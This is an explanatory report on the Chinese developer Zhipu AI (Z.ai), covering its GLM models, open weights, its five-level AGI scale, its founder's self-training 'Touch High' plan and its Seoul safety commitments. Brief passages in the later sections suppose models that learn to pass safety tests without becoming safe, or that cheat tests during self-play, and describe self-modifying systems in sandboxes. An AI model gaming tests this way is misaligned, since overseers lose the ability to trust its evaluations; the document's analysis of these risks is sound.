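# Zhipu AI's five levels of AGI and its Seoul safety pledge

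## What is Zhipu AI, and why do its AGI plans and its safety pledge belong together?

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and since July 2025 it has called itself Z.ai outside China. Its main product is GLM (General Language Model), a family of models, most of which anyone can download and run. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and it describes five levels of progress toward it.

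In May 2024 Zhipu also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese firm among the first 16 signatories. Two others, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. The signatories agreed to assess their models for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks to a tolerable level.

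Zhipu AI's pledge is more likely to constrain it because it wants to build AGI. If its plans succeed, it may one day own a model that it has promised not to release. A maker of translation software could sign the same Seoul commitments and give up almost nothing, since nothing it plans to build is likely to trigger them.

### From a laboratory to the stock exchange

The company grew out of the laboratory of Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua. It dates from 11 June 2019, according to the technology newspaper Digitimes. Tang described the group's history in a letter to staff of 11 July 2026, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published in full in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). In 2006 his group was running AMiner, a search engine for academic papers, on a single desktop computer. Over ten years the group built it into a service with about ten million users, and it now belongs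 to Zhipu. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the group moved its resources into a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which became GLM-130B.

Zhipu appears under several names in the sources. Its Chinese name is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. It went public under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology, which many news reports still use. In June 2026 its board proposed a new English name in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board*, a notice that also set out plans for a second listing in Shanghai. The company published its half-year accounts, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), under the new name, Z.AI Co., Ltd. Its stock code has remained 2513.

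Tang, the founder and chief scientist, wrote the letters in which the company explains its AGI plans. He does not sit on the board. The directors whom Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) listed on 15 June 2026 include chairman Liu Debing, chief executive Zhang Peng, and Li Juanzi, who founded the company with Tang. Zhang Fan, who was chief operating officer as of June 2025, is not on the list either, though a chief operating officer need not be a director.

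Board membership is a poor guide to who controls Zhipu. The company has no single controlling shareholder, but Digitimes, working from the listing documents, names Tang and Liu as the people in effective control. Tang directly owned about 7.4% of the company, and Liu controlled about 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding platform. Together with Li, Zhang Peng and other allies, they controlled about 37% of the votes. Later share issues may have changed these proportions.

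Zhipu's money came from the state and private investors. The Business Times' *China’s Zhipu unveils new AI model, jolting race with DeepSeek*, from February 2026, mentions "a long list of government funds" alongside early investment by the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent. Those two, with Meituan, Ant Group, Xiaomi and the venture firm HongShan, put in 2.5 billion yuan (about US$350 million) in 2023. In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, the Saudi fund Prosperity7 joined a US$400 million round that valued Zhipu at about US$3 billion. Chinese public bodies are also customers. In May 2025 Zhipu won a government contract worth 61 million yuan for projects in Hangzhou.

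Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it, put the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion and described the offering as the first anywhere by a large AI model developer. In the same notice, Linklaters calls AGI the company's "ultimate goal". Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

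### The GLM models and their open weights

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them as open weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

Whether a developer publishes a model's weights matters a great deal for safety. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, because the developer can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. A user with some skill can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

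Zhipu AI has usually published its models. In May 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed many releases, from GLM-130B to GLM-5.1. The table shows its main language models up to December 2026.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | about 745 billion | Yes |
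| GLM-5.1 | Late March 2026 for subscribers; weights on 7 April | about 745 billion | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-June 2026 | about 745 billion | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | about 745 billion | Yes, some time after launch |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | about 750 billion | Not at launch; promised once safety work is complete |

The models since GLM-5 share a base of roughly the same size, which explains how Zhipu could release five of them in ten months. Reports put that base at 700 to 750 billion parameters, and the differences are mostly due to rounding. The newer releases come under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes Zhipu's aim in the spring of building a model that works on one programming task for hours, detects when an approach has stalled and tries another. In one of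 the demonstrations, all of which Zhipu ran itself, GLM-5.1 revised a database program over more than 600 rounds.

GLM-5.4 gets more computation out of about the same number of parameters by passing its input through 28 of its layers twice, a design called Loop Transformer. Zhipu claims that the model matches those with two to three trillion parameters. It plans to release the weights only after finishing its safety measures, according to Japan's Mynavi News in *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Paid access for developers opened on 2 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*.

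The next model, GLM-5.5, should be about four times as large, at some three trillion parameters. Management expected to release it in December 2026, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026). A few days later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times cited unnamed insiders who thought the release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

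### Size and standing at the end of 2026

Zhipu is growing fast and losing money. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 953.9 million yuan (about US$142 million), five times the figure a year earlier, and its net loss was 2 billion yuan. It spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development alone, more than twice its revenue, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* (2026). The company is still small for its fame, with 981 staff according to Google Finance's *Z.AI Co Ltd*.

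Zhipu's market value has changed so much that any figure needs a date. It was HK$51.8 billion (US$6.7 billion) at the offer price in December 2025, according to Caixin Global. Feng's (2026) *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* reported that it passed that mark on 22 June 2026. By mid-August it had dropped from a peak of US$137 billion to roughly US$80 billion, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. Google Finance showed HK$313 billion on 9 October.

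The latest figure for Zhipu's market value is about HK$185 billion (some US$24 billion) on 1 December 2026. It comes from *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German site for retail investors, which would be weak evidence by itself. But multiplying the article's share price by the number of shares implied by Google Finance's October figures gives almost exactly the same value. Zhipu was thus worth about three and a half times its value at the offer price, and a small fraction of its value in June.

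Zhipu is close enough behind the frontier for a promise about severe risks to be more than a formality. In June its model GLM-5.2 ranked second for building web pages on Code Arena, a public ranking of models, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American developer Anthropic. In August GLM-5.2 tied with the best model of Zhipu's Chinese rival DeepSeek on the broader index of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, but trailed both Kimi K3, from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, and the leading American models, according to Business Standard.

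### AGI, safety frameworks and risk thresholds

People in the field use "AGI" loosely. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* describes it as AI "capable of matching or surpassing human intellect", which is close to the common usage. Tang's definition is much more demanding. In the July letter he writes that AGI equals the combined intelligence of all humanity and should be able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. By that standard, a model could outperform most professionals at their own work and still not be AGI.

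A safety framework is a public document in which a developer names the severe risks it tests its models for, sets a risk threshold, and commits in advance to what it will do when a model reaches that threshold. The threshold is the level at which a model's risk counts as intolerable unless the developer reduces it.

Suppose a developer states in writing that none of its models may give an untrained person enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. Before release, it has biologists test what the model can explain and how much its answers would help a beginner. If the model gives that much help, it has crossed the threshold. The developer may then add safeguards and test again, but if the safeguards fail, it does not release the model. Without a written threshold, the developer could look at the same test results and decide they were acceptable, with a launch date approaching and competitors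 ahead of it.

A threshold of this kind concerns what a model can do, whether or not it counts as AGI. A coding model well short of AGI, by Tang's definition or the common one, could still cross a threshold for cyberattacks. Zhipu could therefore have to keep its promise long before it is close to building AGI.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2019 | Tsinghua researchers found Zhipu in Beijing. |
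| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments, the only Chinese firm among the first 16 signatories. |
| January 2025 | The US Commerce Department puts Zhipu on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to export specified US items to it. |
| February 2025 | MiniMax and 01.ai join the Seoul commitments. |
| 8 January 2026 | Zhipu lists in Hong Kong. |
| 12 February 2026 | Zhipu releases GLM-5. |
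| 11 July 2026 | Tang's letter announces the "Touch High" plan. |
| 23 November 2026 | Zhipu releases GLM-5.4 and holds back the weights until it has finished its safety work. |

Under the "Touch High" plan, Zhipu will spend the next two years on the next stage of AGI and forgo quick income from applications. Semafor contrasted this with the usual Chinese preference for getting AI widely used. But Zhipu has not given up income altogether, since its annual recurring revenue reached US$1 billion in the same month, according to Business Standard. Tang wants AI systems that train themselves and can rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment.

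He also makes safety one of the plan's four parts and says it is the one he most wants to stress. Yet the letter, as 华尔街见闻 prints it, gives no level of risk at which Zhipu would hold a model back, and it does not mention the Seoul commitments. Near the end Tang writes, in The Standard's translation, "Anything short of the summit is failure." But the company he founded has promised, in the Seoul commitments, to stop short of the summit under certain conditions.

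## What are Zhipu's five levels toward AGI?

Zhipu's five levels toward AGI are language, solving complex problems, using tools, self-learning, and going beyond humans. Zhang Fan, then the company's chief operating officer, presented them in December 2024 at an industry conference run by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, which published an edited transcript (QbitAI, 2024).

Zhang presented the scale as Zhipu's interpretation of one from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. He said the path to AGI was fairly clear, but he gave no test for any of the levels, so outsiders can't check whether Zhipu has reached one.

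### The levels as Zhang Fan gave them

The first level is language, where Zhang said Zhipu had already done very well. He also said, without citing any trials, that models could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation alone.

At the second level, a model solves complex problems. Zhang's example was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. He compared the change from level 1 to the distinction in psychology between "system 1" thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and "system 2" thinking, which is slow and deliberate. If a company asks for the cheapest way to supply ten shops from two warehouses, a level 1 model produces a plausible plan at once, while a level 2 model first compares the cost of several plans. Zhang didn't name a Zhipu model with this ability, but the company has since released one, GLM-Z1.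 Zhipu trained it on mathematics, code and logic by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers.

The third level is using tools, which Zhang said a model can do in two ways. In the older way, function calling, the model turns a request into a query to another program, such as a weather service, and uses the reply in its answer. This only works if the other program accepts such queries. In the newer way, an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself) operates the screen of a phone, computer or car as a person would.

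Zhang said Zhipu had already released such an agent. He did not name it in this passage, but the description fits AutoGLM. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, had presented an upgraded AutoGLM on 29 November 2024. According to *Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent* (Liu, 2024), it could carry out tasks of more than 50 steps and move between apps. Zhang Peng also admitted that large models were still some distance from replacing human office work.

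Zhang Fan spent longest on level 4, self-learning, where a model would have to teach itself. People improve a model partly by labelling data, for example by marking which of two answers is better. As they do this, the model's intelligence rises toward their own. Zhang asked how people could label the data once the model reached their level, and where it would get more knowledge.

Zhang said that Zhipu was trying to solve this with GLM-Zero and GLM-OS, without explaining what they were. Tang Jie, the founder, had described both earlier in 2024 in his slides *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*. GLM-Zero would write its own instructions, reflect on its answers and criticise them. GLM-OS would put a language model at the centre of a computer system and give it a memory. The model would plan a task, call other programs, take in feedback and refine the plan. Much of GLM-OS would fit just as well under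 level 3, since planning a task and calling other programs is tool use, and only the memory and the self-reflection point toward level 4.

At Level 5, AI would go beyond humans and investigate ultimate questions, such as the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang admitted that the level had a direction but no very clear definition yet. He seems to have taken the wording from Tang, the company's founder. In *GLM*, another set of slides from 2024, Tang imagined a model that surpasses human abilities through self-learning and takes up the same two questions, though he ended that line with a question mark.

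Zhang never said at which level AGI begins. In his account, machines catch up with people at level 4, so AGI in the usual sense would fall around there. Level 5 would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But Tang's more demanding definition of AGI, the combined intelligence of all humanity, is only met at level 5. The company's stated goal could therefore be level 4 or level 5, depending on which leader's account is used.

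### Other versions of the road to AGI

Zhang's list is one of several. Zhipu's leaders have drawn the road to AGI differently before and since, and with different numbers of stages.

| Date | Where | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2023 | Slides by Tang | Language; tools; collaboration; AGI |
| First half of 2024 | Slides by Tang | Text chatbot; chatbot that also handles images and other media; assistant that operates screens; assistant in the physical world; AGI |
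| December 2024 | Talk by Zhang Fan | Language; complex problems; tools; self-learning; beyond humans |
| Mid-2025 | Talk by Zhang Fan | From basic dialogue to collective intelligence |
| March 2026 | Annual results | From writing code to "digital engineers" that plan, test and improve their own work |
| July 2026 | Letter by Tang | Perception; cognition; AGI |

The oldest version is a ten-year plan in Tang's slides, *大模型时代的认知智能*, which probably date from late 2023, judging by the newest models in them. The aim for the first year was to match OpenAI and teach AI language. AI would use tools within three years, and within five it would collaborate with people and reflect on its own decisions. AGI would come after ten years, and would be able to discover scientific laws and have a rudimentary consciousness. Zhang's five levels still include language, tool use and the discovery of scientific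 laws, but not consciousness or dates.

The version from the first half of 2024 includes robots. In Tang's diagram, models move from answering when prompted to acting on their own initiative, first on screens and then in the physical world. Zhang's scale has no level for the physical world, so a system could reach the top without ever acting in it.

Zhang changed the top level within about half a year. At a technology fair in 2025, he said that Zhipu was aligned with OpenAI's roadmap. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, summarised that roadmap as running from basic dialogue to collective intelligence. Collective intelligence is a different achievement from inquiry into the origin of the world, since a thousand AI agents could jointly run an insurance company without investigating how the world began.

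Two more versions are harder to match to Zhang's levels. Press reports in August 2025 described a Zhipu roadmap that also runs from L1 to L5 but begins with pre-trained models, so its first level is a stage in making a model, whereas Zhang's is something a model can do. One of Tang's *GLM* slides is headed "AGI分级" (levels of AGI), but the heading alone does not establish whose levels he meant.

Zhang's levels and Tang's diagrams come from talks and slides. Zhipu has used other schemes when writing for investors. While preparing its Hong Kong listing in 2025, it sorted its products under three human faculties, which it called deep thinking, cognition and tool use. It did not rank them, and by "cognition" it mostly meant handling images, sound and video. The strategy chapter of Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* has no numbered levels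 either. This difference matters because the board puts its name to a results announcement and investors can hold a listed company to what it says there, whereas nobody is accountable for the contents of a slide.

These versions agree fairly well about the early stages but badly about the late ones. Language comes first or nearly first, and tools or screens come in the middle. The top stage is consciousness, collective intelligence, superhuman science or simply "AGI", depending on the version. This is understandable, since Zhipu has already built the things the early stages describe. But the late stages are the ones that matter for safety, and Zhipu has no settled description of them.

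### How the scale compares with OpenAI's and DeepMind's

OpenAI's scale became public in July 2024, after the company showed it to employees at a meeting. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists its five levels as chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that can aid invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's managers placed the company at level 1 and close to level 2, which they described as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools.

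Zhipu's first three levels are almost the same as OpenAI's, but the fourth differs. OpenAI's level 4 is for AI that produces inventions, while Zhipu's is for AI that improves by teaching itself. A system could easily do one without the other. For example, a model that helps chemists find a new drug, but never changes after its developer finishes training it, would reach OpenAI's fourth level but not Zhipu's.

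AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2017, shows the reverse. It learned the board game Go to a superhuman standard by playing against itself, without studying any human games, so it had the ability that defines Zhipu's level 4. Yet it could not hold a conversation, which is level 1. Systems therefore need not reach the levels in the order Zhang listed them, unless each level includes all the levels below it, which he did not say.

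In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that avoids this problem. Their *Levels of AGI* separates performance (how well a system does a task), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and autonomy (how much it does without human direction). On such a scale, AlphaGo Zero scores very high on performance and very low on generality. The performance levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman", and a superhuman system does a wide range of tasks better than all humans. According to Goldman, the researchers put the chatbots of the time at "emerging" and stressed that no system had got beyond that level.

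| | Zhipu (Zhang Fan, 2024) | OpenAI (2024) | Google DeepMind (2023), performance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Which abilities a model has | What kind of work AI can do | How well AI performs compared with people |
| Level 1 | Language | Chatbots | Emerging |
| Level 2 | Solving complex problems | Human-level problem solving | Competent |
| Level 3 | Using tools | Agents that take actions | Expert |
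| Level 4 | Self-learning | Aiding invention | Virtuoso |
| Level 5 | Going beyond humans | Doing the work of an organisation | Superhuman |

Levels in the same row of the table are not equivalent. For example, a chatbot that writes better than almost any novelist would still be at level 1 on OpenAI's scale, but near the top of DeepMind's scale for that one task.

Zhipu's scale mixes performance and autonomy, which DeepMind's researchers keep separate. Solving complex problems is mainly about performance, while using tools is closer to autonomy. Self-learning is neither, because it concerns how a model acquires its abilities. This mix makes the scale easy to explain but hard to use as a measure, since moving up a level does not mean having more of any one quality.

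Goldman criticised OpenAI's scale because AGI, the thing OpenAI says it is building, appears nowhere on it. The same criticism applies to Zhipu's.

### Where a current GLM model stands

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is a useful model to apply the scale to because outside evaluators have ranked it, whereas the early claims for the newer GLM-5.4 come from Zhipu. Some of the more detailed results below are for GLM-5.2's close predecessors, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

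GLM-5.2 has clearly reached Level 1. It has almost as clearly reached Level 2 by Zhang's standard, an ability like that of o1. Its standing on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of reasoning, science and programming, supports this. The index does not settle whether GLM-5.2 matches a person with a doctorate, which is OpenAI's standard, because it compares models only with one another.

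Level 3 is harder to judge. In February 2026 Zhipu published results for GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5 completed 56.2% of them, against 59.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading American models. In Vending Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, GLM-5 ended with $4,432, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and $1,034 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

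GLM can use tools. If that is all level 3 requires, Zhipu reached it in 2024 with AutoGLM, or earlier with function calling. If level 3 means replacing human office work, the standard Zhang Peng brought up in 2024, it could still be some way off, because most employers would not let a model that fails more than four in ten command-line tasks use their computers unsupervised. Zhang Fan's talk gives no reason to prefer one standard to the other.

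The answer at level 4 depends on what "self-learning" means. It could mean only correcting oneself during a task, as GLM-5.1 did in Zhipu's database demonstration. This is close to Tang's description of GLM-Zero, with its self-reflection and self-criticism. GLM-5.2 can take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, so it can refer back to the record of a very long task. But the task doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts the next task without anything it learned unless somebody saves its notes.

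Self-learning could also mean learning without human labels, which is closer to the problem Zhang described. Zhipu's training already includes some of this. In its annual results, Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that its training method lets a model learn from more than 10,000 real software engineering environments. A computer can often check whether code works, so nobody has to mark each answer. But people still build the environments and decide what to reward, and most questions outside programming and mathematics have no automatic check.

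The most demanding meaning is a model that sets its own exercises and trains itself on the results. Zhipu is aiming for this. The Standard reported that under the "Touch High" plan, AI systems would produce new knowledge by playing against each other. Since this is still a goal, Zhipu probably doesn't think GLM-5.2 can already do it.

GLM-5.2 therefore belongs at level 3, on the most sensible reading of the scale. But placing it at level 4 would not contradict anything Zhang said, which is a serious weakness because level 4 would be an obvious place for a risk threshold. No result could show whether a model has reached level 5 until somebody defines that level.

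DeepMind's scale would not give a quick answer either, but it would at least show what evidence is missing. GLM-5.2's second place on Code Arena means that users preferred its web pages to those of nearly all other models. Placing it on DeepMind's scale would require comparing its work with that of human programmers, then doing the same for a wide range of other tasks, which is expensive but possible.

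### Is the scale a product story or a research plan?

A sceptic would say that the five levels are mainly a way of selling models. Zhang was speaking to businesses about how to put large models to commercial use. He said that every level had seen at least some progress, then presented Zhipu's range of products. A scale without pass marks suits this purpose because a company can always be making progress on it and can never fail. Goldman suspected something similar of OpenAI, which could show that it was not lagging behind, without alarming anyone, by saying it was on the verge of level 2.

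The annual results support the sceptic. There the company sums up its strategy in a formula:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

The first term is the capability of the best model, which the company says determines its pricing power. The second is the number of tokens its customers use. This is close to price times quantity, which gives the revenue of any business. In the same announcement, Knowledge Atlas Technology presents a 30% price rise for its programming subscription as part of a trend that shows customers recognising the value of its technology.

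But Zhipu was working on several of the levels long before OpenAI's scale existed. In 2019, Tang's group published a question-answering system that used the distinction between system 1 and system 2, which Zhang brought up at level 2. In 2023 the group released AgentBench, which tested 25 language models in eight settings, including online shopping, databases and a card game, as Tang described in his earlier slides. According to Liu, Zhang Peng traced AutoGLM back to AgentBench and the year and a half of work that followed. So Zhipu had begun work on level 3 more than a year before OpenAI's levels became public.

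Tang's own claim to priority is weaker evidence. He labels his diagram of GLM-Zero "Our Plan since 2019", but it includes GLM-130B, a model from 2022, so he has at least redrawn it since then. His ten-year plan also sets matching OpenAI as the goal for the first year, which makes it hard to believe that the programme owed nothing to OpenAI.

Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue of 724 million yuan, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. The spending shows that the research is real, but not that the five levels decide where the money goes. The best evidence that they do is what happened to level 4. Zhang named self-learning as the next problem in December 2024, and nineteen months later Tang made self-training one of the four parts of the company's main plan.

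The scale is therefore a fairly good guide to what Zhipu will work on next, but a poor guide to how far it has got. A research plan can work without criteria for reaching each level, because its purpose is to guide what people try. But Zhipu also uses the list to claim publicly that it has reached a certain level, and that claim needs such criteria.

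## What have Zhipu's leaders claimed about AGI and its dangers?

Zhipu's leaders have said for years that they can build AGI, but have seldom said when. Tang Jie, the founder, makes the bold claims, while Zhang Peng, the chief executive, is more cautious. In 2026 Tang said he expects to reach AGI by having AI systems train and improve themselves.

He has been less consistent about the dangers. In July he told his staff that safety was the part of the plan he most wanted to stress. In September a Korean news site quoted him as suggesting that safety debates held before AGI arrives may concern only low-level problems.

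### Forecasts before the listing

Tang put two forecasts on one of his 2024 slides, and in both he defined "soon" as 5 to 20 years. In 2019 he expected AI to soon surpass people at any cognitive problem that a computational model can describe. By 2023 he expected AI to soon teach itself, surpass people in every respect and become superintelligent.

The 2019 forecast therefore covers 2024 to 2039, and the 2023 forecast covers 2028 to 2043. Tang gave the same range both times, but that doesn't mean his date slipped, because the 2023 forecast was for superintelligence, a much harder goal. Nobody can show that the 2023 forecast is wrong until 2043. His ten-year plan, from about the same time, was more precise and put AGI at roughly 2033.

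Another slide lists "superalignment" as a research aim, which means making AI that is far more capable than people act in accordance with human values. This is hard because people may be unable to check such a system's work. If it wrote a million lines of code that no engineer could follow, its owners would have to trust the code or throw it away. Tang offered no method for solving the problem. The slides mention a video model from July 2024, so they date from after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

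Zhang Peng was asked about superintelligence in September 2025, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that it could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang thought the concept was too vague to put a date on. He said AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would probably still fall far short in many, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*.

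AI had already surpassed people in some respects, such as playing Go, so the only real forecast in Zhang's answer is that it would not yet surpass them in every respect. That conflicts with the early end of Tang's range, which allows for AI to do so in 2028.

Zhang and Tang also differ about what AGI is. Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment platform Xueqiu, interviewed Zhang, and Geopolitechs published the conversation in English as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Zhang said that AGI was very probably achievable unless it was defined absurdly, and that the main question was how long it would take. He mentioned one common definition, average human ability across a range of skills. AI could meet that standard long before it met Tang's.

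Zhang added that Zhipu had its own definition of AGI, without giving it. But in January 2026, Tang wrote to the staff that nobody, including Zhipu, could yet define AGI precisely or say which technical route would lead to it.

### Two accounts of the gap with the United States

Tang made that admission in a letter to staff on 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu went public. He conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the company had sometimes lost its way and let short-term gains distract it, and said the rise of DeepSeek had woken it up. He named four priorities for 2026: releasing GLM-5, designing a new model architecture, making reinforcement learning carry over better to new tasks, and preparing for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release.

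He also claimed that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 had caught up with the world's top models. But two days later, on 10 January, Tang doubted that China had narrowed the gap with the United States, despite its success with open models. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, with speakers from several Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers the conference in translation.

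Both statements could be true, because a Chinese model could match the American models on sale while American laboratories had better ones in development. But the doubt is more believable, because a company that has just sold shares gains little by playing down its own position. It also fits Tang's 2024 slides, in which he described Chinese research as a generation behind GPT-4. On another slide, though, he claimed that a version of GLM-4 performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

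Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the conference that the gap exists because China can't make enough advanced chips and too few of its researchers take risky bets. His examples included continual learning, which people hesitate to work on because nobody knows whether it can be done. Tang had put continual learning on Zhipu's list that week, so Zhipu was taking at least one risk of the kind Yao found missing.

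Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* that American companies still seemed several months ahead in September and had more computing power.

### The letter of 11 July 2026

Tang set out his most detailed plan, "Touch High", in his July letter, "The giant wave has arrived". Zhipu "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" for two years under the plan, as translated by Jiang (2026) in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*.

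The pledge concerns only applications, which are products built on top of a model, such as a travel-booking assistant. Tang did not promise to stop selling access to Zhipu's models or its programming subscription, so the company could keep its word while its revenue grew quickly.

Instead of chasing that income, Zhipu would concentrate on four aims: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and safety governance.

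Tang explained the aim of long tasks in posts on X in May, calling them the most likely breakthrough of the year. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) summarises his argument that today's model is like a well-read consultant who answers one question at a time. Tang wants something closer to an employee, who takes a goal, breaks it into steps, tries things, fails, and delivers a result after hours or weeks.

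His example was a hacker looking for a flaw in software. The hacker must read the code, set up a test system, try several attacks, rule out false alarms and confirm the result. AI doesn't have to be more talented than the best hackers to compete with them, because thousands of copies can work around the clock.

Tang was describing a commercial opportunity, but the same ability is one of the severe risks that safety researchers worry about most. If Zhipu builds a model that can carry out long tasks, anyone who downloads its open weights will also have the equivalent of a thousand tireless hackers.

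He imagines a society of thousands of autonomous agents with different skills and personalities. They would debate, review one another's code and share out computing resources, according to 星岛头条's *智谱内部信揭Touch High战略* (2026). A person would supervise them about as much as a passenger supervises a self-driving car.

Tang writes that a model's safety constraints must become more robust as the model becomes more capable. His main direction for safety research is mechanistic interpretability, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Researchers in this field try to work out from a model's internal calculations why it gives a particular answer. This would be useful for a model that trains itself, because the model might learn to pass its safety tests without becoming safe. But the field is young, and Tang doesn't explain in the letter what Zhipu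 would do if its researchers found something concerning in a model's calculations.

### How a model would train itself

Self-training is the most ambitious part of the plan. Tang describes it as turning computing power into fuel for evolution, and it has three components in 星岛头条's account:

- a "factory" for synthetic data, which is training material that AI produces
- self-play, in which AI systems compete and so create knowledge "out of nothing"
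- permission for the system to restructure its own code inside a secure sandbox, a computing environment cut off from everything else

Tang gives no worked example, but the first two could fit together in programming. One copy of a model writes a program with a hidden fault, along with a test that exposes it. Another copy tries to repair the program, and a computer runs the test. If the repair works, the copy that made it gets a reward, and the repair goes into the training data without anyone having to label it. The copy that sets the problems gets a reward when they are neither trivial nor impossible, so the problems get harder as the repairs improve.

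This depends on the test, which decides the winner as the rules do in Go. Many questions have no such test. If two models argued about whether a new school policy would help poor children, the winner might only be the better debater. Self-play could also teach a model to cheat, for instance by writing code that passes the test without fixing the bug. It is therefore an exaggeration to say the knowledge comes "out of nothing", since it comes from whatever decides who won.

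The sandbox may hold a system that is rewriting its own code, but Zhipu wants to use the improved model, so it must let the model out at some point. People then have to judge a model they did not fully design.

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called it "nonsense" that AI would start producing better and better AI by itself. He was talking about the field in general, not Zhipu. He argued that to improve itself recursively, a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world, so self-play inside a sandbox would not meet his standard.

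### Safety and self-improvement, September to November 2026

In a 17 September post reported by the business newspaper 第一财经, Tang wrote that Zhipu had moved a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely onto Chinese-made chips within two weeks and made it process 3.2 times as much. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work.

Tang thought the several layers of automatic checks his team had built, which showed the agent whether each change worked, were more important than the speed. Tasks with such checks are also good training material, so every task the agent finishes can be used to train its successor. Tang wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving the process that builds AI, was still far off. But a small loop had started, in which the model improves the system that runs it.

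The same month, Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a roadmap that helps put this claim in context. It divides self-improvement into five stages, ranging from AI that carries out improvement procedures people designed to AI that keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. CNA adds that an improvement counts only if it outlasts the task and successor systems inherit it.

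Zhipu's loop seems to belong near the bottom of that scale. People chose the goal and built the checks, and making a model run faster doesn't make it more intelligent. Tang wrote only that the finished tasks could train the next model, which is not evidence that they have.

In the same month, he reportedly said that if models have not reached true AGI, the safety under discussion may still be a low-level problem. The Korean site OhmyNews quoted the remark in Korean translation, in a commentary that portrays China as speeding up while America slows down, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

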